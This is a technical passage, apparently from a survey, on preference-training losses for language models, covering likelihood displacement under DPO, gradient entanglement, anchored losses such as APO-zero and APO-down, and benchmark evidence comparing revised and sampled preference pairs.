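Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a big drawback, and the benefit may not carry over to ordinary data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3-8B on the remaining pairs. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4% with plain DPO on all the data, 8.1% with the best-scoring 90% of pairs and 6.2% with the best-scoring half. The drop from 9.4% to 8.1% could be noise, but neither filtered result suggests that filtering helps.

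The refusal experiment also doesn't show why the bad pairs hurt training. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest CHES scores, but in these pairs the preferred answer was also hardly better than the rejected one. A developer could have removed most of them using the refusal labels, without computing CHES.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint movement of the two probabilities through their gradients. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, and for a small step the log-probabilities change by about

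$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current margin. The inner product appears in both lines, so neither answer moves independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap cannot shrink in this approximation. The individual probabilities can do any of three things.

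| Condition | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 < \langle g_w, g_l \rangle < \lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| $\lVert g_l \rVert^2 < \langle g_w, g_l \rangle < \lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

For example, if the squared gradient lengths are 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 3, the preferred answer gains 1 unit and the rejected one loses 6. If the inner product is 5 instead, the preferred answer loses 1 and the rejected one loses 4. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer, which makes it more common for both probabilities to fall than for both to rise.

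Shared tokens matter because making a word more likely in one context usually makes it more likely in a similar context too. The word's gradients in the two contexts therefore point in nearly the same direction, which raises the inner product. Yuan and colleagues analyze two answers that differ in one token in the middle, using a simplified model that learns its token scores directly. Training doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens before the difference, and it makes the preferred token more likely. The shared tokens that follow become less likely in the preferred answer if they were more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one.

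The losses can add up to more than the gain. Suppose the preferred and rejected tokens start out equally likely, which gives the preferred one a gain of 1 unit. Suppose also that each later position has two possible tokens, and that the one both answers use has a probability of 0.8 in the preferred answer and 0.6 in the rejected one. By their formula, each later token loses 0.08 units, so 13 of them lose 1.04 units, more than the preferred token gained.

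A test on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, showed the same pattern. The model labeled tweets as positive or negative. The preferred answer gained probability when both answers were one word, lost some when both continued with "sentiment", and lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

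The inner-product condition did not hold up as well. In both cases with shared endings, it predicted that the preferred answer's probability would rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose. The condition helps explain displacement, but developers shouldn't rely on it to predict when displacement will happen.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 very common tokens, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, made up 86% of the overlap between preferred and rejected answers in a widely used dataset of ordinary preference pairs. Masking such tokens in the DPO margin made the gradients of the two answers less similar at every point measured. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate modestly, from 49.7% to 52.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 52.1% to 53.4%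 on Arena-Hard. The method suits revised pairs less well, because a revision that removes needless bold type would consist almost entirely of masked tokens.

Dutulescu and colleagues instead use gradients to choose the tokens. Their loss reduces the penalty on a token in the rejected answer when its gradient is similar to that of the preferred answer, because lowering that token's probability would also lower the probability of text the policy should keep.

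### Does this count against revised pairs?

The objection to revised pairs is that if similar answers cause displacement, deliberately making answers similar should cause a lot of it. Razin and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in controlled settings, that pairs with small edit distances can cause displacement. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, gives this risk as a reason for using a loss that penalizes any drop in the preferred answer's probability. The next section covers such anchored losses.

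Edit distance did not identify the harmful pairs in UltraFeedback, which is evidence against the objection. If overlap in wording were enough to cause displacement, the better answers in the closest pairs should have lost the most probability, and they didn't. But Jiang and colleagues' split by edit distance showed that even in the closest sixth of that dataset, the two answers differ on average by much more than one word.

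CHES doesn't resolve the question either, because its two versions give conflicting results for revised pairs. The table uses made-up but reasonable numbers. The preferred answer has 200 tokens, every average hidden embedding has length 1, and the inner product of the two answers' average embeddings is 0.8 for independent answers and 0.98 for a revised pair.

| Pair | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
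|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, rejected has 200 tokens | −8,000 | −0.20 |
| Revised pair, rejected has 200 tokens | −800 | −0.02 |
| Independent answers, rejected has 300 tokens | 8,000 | −0.20 |

The revised pair has the middle value of the three on the plain score, which predicted displacement well. It has the highest value on the length-normalized score, which Razin and colleagues used for filtering and which would be zero for two identical answers. A filter that kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores would probably discard nearly every revised pair. Razin and colleagues did not test either score on revised pairs.

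The theorem about shared tokens may also apply less to revised pairs than it seems to. It assumes that the shared words after the edit are more likely in the preferred answer, but in a revised pair the policy wrote those words after its own mistake. On average, text is more likely in the context that produced it than in any other. If the shared word has a probability of 0.6 after the correction and 0.8 after the mistake, the same formula gives a gain of 0.16 per token instead of a loss. The reviser keeps only the words that still fit the correction, which should weaken this effect, and the theorem's model is very simple. Still, the assumption fits pairs made by inserting an error into a good answer better than it fits pairs made by repairing a bad one.

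Training can also affect near copies through spillover from one answer to another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lightly edited preferred answers, for instance by swapping in synonyms, and found that when training raised the probability of the originals, the probability of the edited versions rose too. The paper offers this spillover as a possible cause of displacement. The rejected answer in a revised pair is itself a near copy of the preferred one, so training that lowers the rejected answer's probability could also lower the preferred answer's.

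Fodeh and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, using pairs of structured records that differ very little. The preferred answer was a correct record, and the rejected one was the same record with a realistic error inserted, such as a label that the model often confused with the right one. In six models that had already been through SFT on the correct records, plain DPO changed the main labeling score on clinical messages by −5.1 to +3.4 points, averaging −0.6. With an added term that raises the probability of any preferred token when it is too low, the average change was a gain of 4.5 points. In a second task, finding relations between scientific terms, the average gains were 0.6 points without the term and 7.9 with it.

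Plain DPO can therefore miss most of the benefit of training on pairs with tiny differences. Displacement could explain this, but so could the gradient dilution that Fodeh and colleagues describe, and a benchmark score can't show which is the cause. These pairs were also made by inserting errors rather than repairing them.

A developer can control the length of the shared ending. If a pair stops right after the correction, there are no later tokens to lose probability. Yakovleva and colleagues write out a DPO loss of this kind for their edits. It compares only the corrected span with the original one, given the same preceding text.

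### A small edit and a small improvement

Much of the confusion about similar answers comes from mixing up how much their text differs with how much their quality differs. Two answers can differ a little in one and a lot in the other.

| | Small difference in text | Large difference in text |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference in quality | "About 40 people" and "roughly 40 people" | Two polite refusals in different words |
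| Large difference in quality | "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" | A correct proof and an answer to another question |

A good revision belongs in the bottom left, and one that fixes nothing belongs in the top left. Huang and Goyal measure the two kinds of difference separately. They use edit distance and the difference in log-probability under the reference model to measure how far apart the answers are, and a reward model's scores to measure how much better one is. They score a pair highly when the gap in quality is large and the distances are small.

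Pang and colleagues studied how the difference in quality between paired answers affects training. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each group, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The wider the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. When the ratings were close, the loss fell more slowly and the model less often learned to rank the pairs correctly.

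Their method, MixDPO, keeps the close pairs but trains on them with SFT instead of DPO. It sorts the data from the widest gap to the narrowest, applies DPO until the gap drops below 0.5, and then runs SFT on only the preferred answers in the remaining 7,387 pairs. SFT can't cause displacement because its loss has no term that lowers the probability of either answer.

On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. Training on the close pairs with SFT gave a better result than dropping them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that similar pairs can hold useful information even when a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it.

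But MixDPO is fragile. On Arena-Hard, the same model's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Raising the threshold for the switch from 0.5 to 1 cut the AlpacaEval 2 score to 6.5%, and swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest cut it to 8.7%, both below plain DPO. Pang and colleagues attribute the trouble with close pairs to likelihood displacement, but their training curves show the loss and the margin, not the probability of the preferred answers. Pairs with close ratings are also more likely to be mislabeled, which would slow learning even without displacement.

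Pang and colleagues' data suggests that quality and similarity are different things. Answers with wider rating gaps were, if anything, closer in meaning according to a separate embedding model, though Pang and colleagues attribute this to that model's limits. But when they sorted the data by closeness in meaning instead of by rating gap, the AlpacaEval 2 score was only 8.8%, so the benefit of MixDPO did not come from treating similar answers as a special case.

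The revised pairs to drop, or to use only for SFT, are therefore those in which a judge or a test finds little improvement. Similar wording alone doesn't justify applying MixDPO's rule, because a one-word edit can make a large difference in quality, for example by correcting a dangerous dose.

### What to monitor during training

Most training software reports the loss, the margin and the share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly. All of these can improve while the preferred answers become less likely. A developer should therefore also plot the average log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers as separate curves, for both training and held-out pairs.

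*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. A check early in training would have missed the decline, so it is important to track both log-probabilities for the whole run. Saving a copy of the model at regular intervals makes it possible to return to a version from before the decline.

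For revised pairs, the preferred answer's log-probability is more useful when split into the shared opening, the edited tokens and the shared text after the edit. If the edited tokens gain 3 units and the text after them loses 8, the policy is learning the correction, and the overall loss of 5 comes from text the revision left unchanged. If the edited tokens lose probability, the policy is failing to learn the correction, which is much worse. Fodeh and colleagues track something similar, the share of important tokens in the preferred answer whose probability is below a threshold.

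CHES scores can flag risky pairs before training, but computing them can take longer than the training itself. Pang and colleagues spent 50 minutes on eight H100 processors scoring 60,000 pairs, and 40 minutes training on them.

The developer can't tell from any of these numbers where the lost probability went. To find out, they have to generate new answers to the training prompts with each saved checkpoint and read some of them or run a test on them. In the refusal experiment, counting refusals every few hundred steps would have revealed the problem long before the end of the run.

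## Choosing a training loss: anchored preference optimization

A developer can also deal with displacement by changing the loss. DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, while an anchored objective also specifies whether each probability should rise or fall. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed two such losses, called anchored preference optimization (APO), alongside CLAIR. APO-zero raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, while APO-down lowers both. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how the preferred answers compare with what the policy already writes, and preference labels don't contain that information.

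### Comparing the preferred answers with the policy

Suppose a dataset's preferred answers score about 8 out of 10 and its rejected answers about 6. Training that makes the preferred answers more likely would improve a policy whose answers usually score 5, but it would worsen one whose answers usually score 9. The labels are identical in both cases, and DPO treats both policies the same way.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback dataset came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, based on the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. A dataset like this becomes less suitable as policies improve, even if every label is correct.

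D'Oosterlinck points out in *Addressing Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* that a strong model can learn from the contrast between two answers that are both worse than its own. If the answer worth 8 gives its sources and the answer worth 6 doesn't, the model could learn to give sources without becoming more likely to write either answer.

Revised pairs are the easiest to classify. The policy wrote the rejected answer, so a revision that improves it is better than at least one of the policy's answers. In an on-policy sampled pair, the preferred answer is the better of two ordinary attempts, so it is usually slightly above the policy's average. The answers in an off-policy pair could be of any quality.

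### The losses and their gradients

Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. A positive reward means that training has made the answer more likely. For one pair, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero has one term for each answer and none that compares them. In APO-down, the first term pushes the preferred answer's probability down, and the second widens the margin between the two answers, so the rejected answer's probability has to fall further. Both losses start at 0 and approach −1 at best.

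The slope of the logistic function is $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z))$. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the gradient of each reward is $\beta g_w$ or $\beta g_l$. Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, which gives these steps:

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\sigma(r_l - r_w)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

$$\text{APO-zero:}\quad \beta\,\big[\delta(r_w)\,g_w - \delta(r_l)\,g_l\big]$$

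$$\text{APO-down:}\quad \beta\,\big[\big(\delta(r_w - r_l) - \delta(r_w)\big)\,g_w - \delta(r_w - r_l)\,g_l\big]$$

Every reward is zero at the start of training, where $\sigma(0)$ is 1/2 and $\delta(0)$ is 1/4. DPO's first step is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(g_w - g_l)$ and APO-zero's is $\tfrac{\beta}{4}(g_w - g_l)$, which points in the same direction but is half as long. In APO-down the two terms for the preferred answer cancel, which leaves $-\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,g_l$, so the first step only pushes the rejected answer down. As the margin grows, $\delta(r_w - r_l)$ drops below $\delta(r_w)$ and the loss begins to push the preferred answer down as well.

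If the two gradients are similar enough for DPO's first step to lower the preferred answer's probability, APO-zero's first step lowers it too, but its later steps can reverse this displacement. In the earlier example, the squared gradient lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5. DPO always gives the two answers equal weight, so if these gradients stayed the same, the preferred answer would lose probability at every step. With APO-zero, the rejected answer's reward moves away from zero faster, so its weight shrinks faster. The preferred answer starts to recover once its weight is more than 1.25 times the rejected answer's, which happens when $r_w$ is about −0.18 and $r_l$ is about −1. Real gradients change during training, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

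The weights shrink because the logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides.

| Reward | Weight $\delta$ | Share of the starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 or −1 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 or −2 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 4 or −4 | 0.018 | 7% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 4 means the answer's log-probability has changed by 40, or an average of 0.2 per token in a 200-token answer. Once training has changed an answer's log-probability this much, further training on it has very little effect.

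The fading limits the effect of mislabeled pairs. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the policy keeps ranking against their labels, and some of those labels are wrong. APO-zero gradually stops pushing on these pairs. But it also stops pushing up a correctly labeled preferred answer whose reward has fallen to −4, when a strong push is most needed, so it is better at stopping a small fall in reward than at reversing a large one.

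### Two outcomes with the same gap

Suppose that training could end with either $r_w = 1$ and $r_l = -1$, or $r_w = -1$ and $r_l = -3$. The gap between the rewards is 2 in both cases, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely in the first case and about 22,000 times less likely in the second.

| Loss | Outcome (1, −1) | Outcome (−1, −3) | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
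| DPO | 0.127 | 0.127 | Neither |
| APO-zero | −0.462 | −0.222 | (1, −1) |
| APO-down | −0.150 | −0.612 | (−1, −3) |

The APO-zero loss in the first outcome is $-\sigma(1) + \sigma(-1) = -0.731 + 0.269 = -0.462$. The APO-down loss in the second is $\sigma(-1) - \sigma(2) = 0.269 - 0.881 = -0.612$. DPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(2)$ in both columns, so which outcome occurs depends on how the two gradients interact.

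The second outcome is the likelihood displacement described in the previous section, and APO-down is designed to cause it. This makes sense if the preferred answer is worse than what the policy would otherwise write, because the lost probability may go to better answers. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, so reading the policy's new answers during training is even more important with APO-down.

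### Paired KTO and other anchored losses

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) was one of the methods that led to APO. It normally trains on single answers with a label of good or bad, instead of pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wrote a version for pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(r_w - \beta K) - \sigma(\beta K - r_l)$$

Here $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, a measure of how far the policy as a whole has moved. It is zero at the start and never negative. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the loss is the same as

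$$-\sigma(r_w - \beta K) + \sigma(r_l - \beta K) - 1$$

When $K$ is zero, this loss equals APO-zero minus a constant, so training starts the same way with either loss. As training changes the policy, the anchor rises from zero to $\beta K$. If $\beta K$ is 0.5, the loss pushes the preferred answer's reward above 0.5 and the rejected answer's below it. A rejected answer with a reward of 0.3 is then on the correct side of the anchor, even though it has become more likely than before training.

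KTO already raises the preferred answer's probability, which may explain why it works well without a preliminary round of SFT on the preferred answers, while DPO benefits from one. For the same reason, paired KTO, like APO-zero, is a poor choice when the preferred answers are worse than the policy's.

Other losses, such as the one in the Bielik report, anchor only the preferred answer. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses a variant called APO-up, which adds a reward to DPO for making the preferred answer more likely. The reward levels off as the answer's probability rises. The paper reports that this made training much more stable. Neither loss has a setting for cases where the policy should write the preferred answer less often.

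### Picking the loss for a dataset

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose using APO-zero when the preferred answers are generally better than the policy's own, and APO-down when they are generally worse. Their benchmark results fit this rule for three of their four datasets, but not for the stronger-model pairs.

The Amazon translation data supports the second half of the rule. The post-edits were generally worse than the new model's own translations, and the loss that lowered the probability of both answers worked far better than DPO. Unlike APO-down, that loss also kept the model's own translations likely, so the probability taken from the two answers could shift to better ones.

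A developer can get a rough idea of which case applies by looking up how the models that wrote the answers rank against the policy. Comparing the answers themselves is more reliable. The policy writes new answers to a few hundred of the prompts, and a judge compares each one with the preferred answer, in both orders. With 200 prompts, the sampling error on the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points. If the preferred answers win 60% of the comparisons, APO-zero is the natural choice. A win rate of 52% is inconclusive, and short training runs with each loss would be more informative.

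For revised pairs, the quality check in the previous stage already compares the revision with the policy's own answer, so its results mostly determine which loss to use. If the policy has changed since the revisions were made, the check is worth repeating with new answers, because an improved policy's answers can be better than the revisions, which would make APO-down a better fit than APO-zero.

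A large dataset may contain both kinds of pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring the answers with a reward model and using the scores to choose the loss for each pair, but they leave this to future work. The reward model's errors, such as a bias toward long answers, would then affect the choice of loss.

### Probabilities on held-out pairs

To compare the losses in practice, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes over each of their four datasets and tracked the probabilities the model gave to the answers in 100 held-out pairs from each. On every dataset, APO-zero produced the highest rewards for both answers, and APO-down produced the lowest. DPO's rewards followed APO-zero's in the early steps, then dropped towards APO-down's for the rest of training.

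The gradients explain the early part, since DPO and APO-zero start in the same direction. In the later part, DPO behaves like APO-down, which is meant for preferred answers that are worse than the policy's, so DPO is a poor fit for revised pairs.

The rejected answers also received their highest rewards under APO-zero, although its second term pushes those rewards down. One likely reason is the spillover between similar answers.

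In the CLAIR curves, the rejected answers were still more likely than the revisions after training. The rewards had moved in the right direction, but not far enough to close the original gap in likelihood. A loss that drops the reference model and compares the two probabilities directly would therefore treat almost every revised pair as misranked and keep updating the model to correct it.

These curves can't show whether the policy learned anything useful. They looked very similar for the CLAIR pairs and the stronger-model pairs, but the benchmark results were completely different.

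### Released models trained with APO

The best-documented model trained with APO is SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the developers used the public Tulu 3 preference data for direct answers. For answers with written reasoning, they generated new pairs, using Qwen3-32B for the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones.

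These are not revised pairs, and SmolLM3 wrote neither answer in the new ones. They have the fixed roles that Curci and colleagues warn about. But the preferred answers come from a much stronger model than SmolLM3, so APO-zero is the right choice under the selection rule.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that the team chose a loss by testing several on instruction-following pairs. APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT model, and it also did best overall on benchmarks of other skills, including competition mathematics. The final run used 169,000 pairs, though in tests as few as 2,000 were enough to improve on the SFT model.

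The team tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99 and got the best results at 0.1. Lower values made the model worse than it had been before preference training. In these losses, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model, because the gradient shrinks only when $\beta$ times the change in log-probability is large. Hugging Face describes the effect the other way round, with a low $\beta$ keeping the policy close to the reference model.

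In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) followed the same recipe for an Italian and English model from the company Engineering Group. They took prompts from their SFT data, generated pairs with the same two Qwen3 models, and trained on about a billion tokens. Between the SFT stage and the APO stage, the model's score rose from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 53 to 70 on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, about five more questions out of 30. They did not run DPO for comparison, so the gain could come from the strong model's answers as easily as from the loss.

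The LFM2 models from Liquid AI come closer to using revised pairs. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI sampled five answers per prompt from the policy, added any existing answers from the source data, and had a group of language models score them. It used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. For prompts about following instructions, it then revised the preferred answer with CLAIR. In standard CLAIR, the rejected answer is the unrevised original. Here it is a different sample, so the revision improves the preferred answer without making the two answers alike.

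Liquid AI's loss is a weighted sum of a DPO term and an APO-zero term, with each reward divided by the length of its answer. The report gives an example setting that combines both but doesn't specify the weights for the released models. It lists a $\beta$ of 5. Because of the division by length, this is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.025 for a 200-token answer, compared with the usual 0.1.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), a research project rather than a released model, uses the pairs that most resemble minimal revisions. The two answers in each pair differ by a single noun phrase or special token. The paper uses APO-zero instead of DPO because differences this small are known to cause displacement. This is a sensible reason, even though the first training steps under the two losses move the model in the same direction.

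### Independent comparisons with DPO

Hugging Face's tests favor APO-zero, but a more systematic comparison found no clear advantage over DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tuned eight losses separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ for each. With Llama-3.1-8B and UltraFeedback, APO-zero won 17.3% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard and DPO won 19.0%. The uncertainty is nearly two points either way, so this difference alone is weak evidence that DPO is better. When a 3-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, APO-zero was slightly ahead, at 92.6% to DPO's 91.2%.

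The broader pattern across the eight losses is stronger evidence. Four of them compare the two answers directly, as DPO does, and the other four, including APO-zero, treat each answer separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first group did better as a group on every measure, and no other way of dividing the eight losses into two groups would have given a larger difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses that treat each answer separately keep adjusting the policy on pairs it already ranks correctly, which uses capacity that could go to harder pairs. They didn't test APO-down or revised pairs.

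They also prove that APO-zero's gradient points in the same direction as DPO's when $\beta$ is close to zero. Even so, experiments with speech models show that the choice of loss still matters at small $\beta$. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained CosyVoice, a text-to-speech model, with human recordings as the preferred answers and the model's own speech as the rejected ones. The table gives the share of words that came out wrong and the average change in the log-probability of a fixed set of recordings.

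| Training | Word error rate | Change per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87% | 0 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 4.59% | −0.348 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 29.78% | −3.473 |
| APO-zero, β = 0.1 | 3.73% | +0.083 |
| APO-zero, β = 0.01 | 3.77% | +0.056 |

With the smaller $\beta$, DPO ruined the model and APO-zero hardly changed it. The proof still holds, but it assumes the rewards stay near zero. In the last row of the table, the log-probability of the model's original speech fell by 9.2 per token. Over 200 tokens, that is a reward of about −18 even with a $\beta$ of 0.01, so APO-zero had long since stopped pushing the rejected answers down. DPO gives both answers the same weight, so it can't stop pushing on one while it continues with the other.

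APO-zero's advantage disappeared when the preferred speech came from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger speech model. The error rate was 3.27% with DPO and 3.32% with APO-zero, although DPO had again made the preferred speech less likely. This result doesn't fit the selection rule well. After Vu and colleagues converted the audio into CosyVoice's own tokens, the Qwen3-TTS speech was still clearer than CosyVoice's, but the human recordings were hardly clearer. APO-zero should therefore have helped most with Qwen3-TTS.

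Making the preferred answer more likely doesn't guarantee better output either. When Vu and colleagues trained a second speech model, GPT-SoVITS, on the human recordings with APO-zero, the recordings became more likely, but the error rate on the same test rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. With DPO, it was 18.12%.

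## Revised pairs tested against sampled pairs

The best-known evidence for revised pairs comes from one experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who trained the same model on four kinds of pair with five losses. With the best loss for each dataset, revised pairs improved the model's answers to hard questions more than sampled pairs did. But this advantage depends on the loss, and it is smaller on a second set of questions and absent on AlpacaEval 2.

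### One model, four datasets, five losses

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all four datasets used the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo revised the policy's answers for the revised pairs, judged two of the policy's answers for the on-policy sampled pairs, and wrote new answers for the stronger-model pairs. The off-policy sampled pairs came directly from UltraFeedback. Filtering left about 32,000 on-policy sampled pairs and 29,000 of each of the other three kinds. The figure in the paper's abstract is 32,000 revised pairs, but the dataset released by Contextual AI, the company behind the research, has 29,100.

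D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the policy on each dataset with DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, paired KTO, and SFT on the preferred answers alone. They trained each of the 20 runs for 18 epochs (passes over the data) and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each epoch. All the preference losses used a $\beta$ of 0.1. Training cut off every answer after 512 tokens, so edits beyond that point had no effect.

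The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions from 16 older benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo grades each answer against a known correct one. The test ranks models in nearly the same order as human voters on Chatbot Arena (rank correlation 0.96). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two versions with different questions, from June and August 2024, on which the policy started at 41.45% and 40.5% respectively.

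The table shows how many percentage points the best checkpoint of each run gained on the June version.

| Pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 0.55 | 2.15 | 0.95 | **7.65** | −1.05 |
| On-policy sampled | 4.00 | 2.45 | 0.65 | **4.65** | 3.65 |
| Off-policy sampled | 1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | 0.80 | **2.70** |
| Stronger-model | −5.00 | −1.20 | **2.45** | −1.70 | −6.50 |

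The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the 17-point gap between the policy and GPT-4 Turbo.

### The argument for the small difference

In both revised pairs and stronger-model pairs, the policy wrote the rejected answers and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred ones. With APO-zero, revised pairs raised the June score by 7.65 points, while stronger-model pairs lowered it by 1.70. Because the same model wrote the preferred answers in both cases, its strength can't explain why the results differed. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the small difference between the answers in a revised pair is a major cause of the improvement.

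The SFT results support part of this argument. Imitating the answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch raised the June score by 2.45 points and the August score by 5.05, while imitating its revisions raised them by 0.95 and 2.70. The answers in the stronger-model pairs were therefore good training material, and on the June questions they did harm only when the loss compared them with the policy's own answers. This is probably because SFT trains the policy to reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's habits as often as they occur, while a preference loss rewards it for exaggerating any difference between GPT-4 Turbo's answers and its own.

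But the two datasets differ in more than the size of the difference within each pair. A revision that keeps much of the policy's wording is also closer to something the policy might have written, and the policy may learn more from such nearly on-policy text whether or not the rejected answer resembles it. The preferred answers in both datasets were unlikely under the policy, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but those in one dataset could still be much more likely than those in the other.

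In a range of other datasets, Huang and Goyal measured the edit distance between paired answers and the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Models' AlpacaEval scores improved more when either was smaller, with a correlation of −0.51 between improvement and edit distance and −0.55 between improvement and the log-probability gap.

A cleaner test would keep each revision as the preferred answer but replace the rejected answer with a new sample from the policy. The preferred answers would be as good and as likely as before, but they would no longer share their text with the rejected ones. If the policy still gained 7 points, the small difference between the two answers in each pair could not be the cause. Liquid AI made pairs much like these for part of the 700,000-conversation dataset described in the *LFM2 Technical Report*, but to train a product rather than to answer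 this question.

### The lead depends on the loss and the test

The next table compares revised pairs with on-policy sampled pairs, their closest competitor, on every test. The averages cover all 18 checkpoints of a run, and every figure is a gain over the starting model.

| Test | Revised, DPO | Sampled, DPO | Revised, APO-zero | Sampled, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, best checkpoint | 0.55 | 4.00 | 7.65 | 4.65 |
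| June, average | −1.68 | 0.56 | 2.93 | 0.02 |
| August, best checkpoint | 5.05 | 5.20 | 5.95 | 5.35 |
| August, average | 2.77 | 2.71 | 4.39 | 2.19 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 2.65 | 4.98 | 5.08 | 5.51 |

With DPO, sampled pairs were well ahead of revised pairs on the June questions and level with them on the August ones. Both tests used the same checkpoints, so changing the questions alone moved the gap between the best checkpoints by more than three points. Differences of that size on one version of the test are therefore weak evidence, including both the three-point lead of revised pairs with APO-zero and their deficit with DPO.

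These figures give a developer who plans to use DPO little reason to pay for revisions. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of the poor June result, since DPO made the revised answers less likely as training went on. However, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried only one value of $\beta$, and another might have suited DPO better. Jiang and colleagues also got better question-answering results from plain DPO after revising their pairs, though a reference answer guided their reviser.

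Contextual AI advertised the work as roughly doubling the improvement from conventional methods. This matches the June results, in which revised pairs with APO-zero gained 7.65 points and sampled pairs with DPO gained 4.00, but that comparison changes both the data and the loss. With APO-zero for both, revised pairs gained 1.6 times as much as sampled pairs, while with DPO for both, they gained about a seventh as much. On the August questions, revised pairs with APO-zero gained 5.95 points and sampled pairs with DPO gained 5.20, a ratio of only 1.1.

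Sampled pairs did better on AlpacaEval 2. Their best result was a gain of 7.63 points with APO-down, while the best for revised pairs was 5.08 with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give less weight to this test because a judge model decides which answer is better without knowing the correct one. They also doubt its correction for length. The correction estimates how a model would do with shorter answers, but this requires some short answers from that model, and a model that always writes at length provides none.

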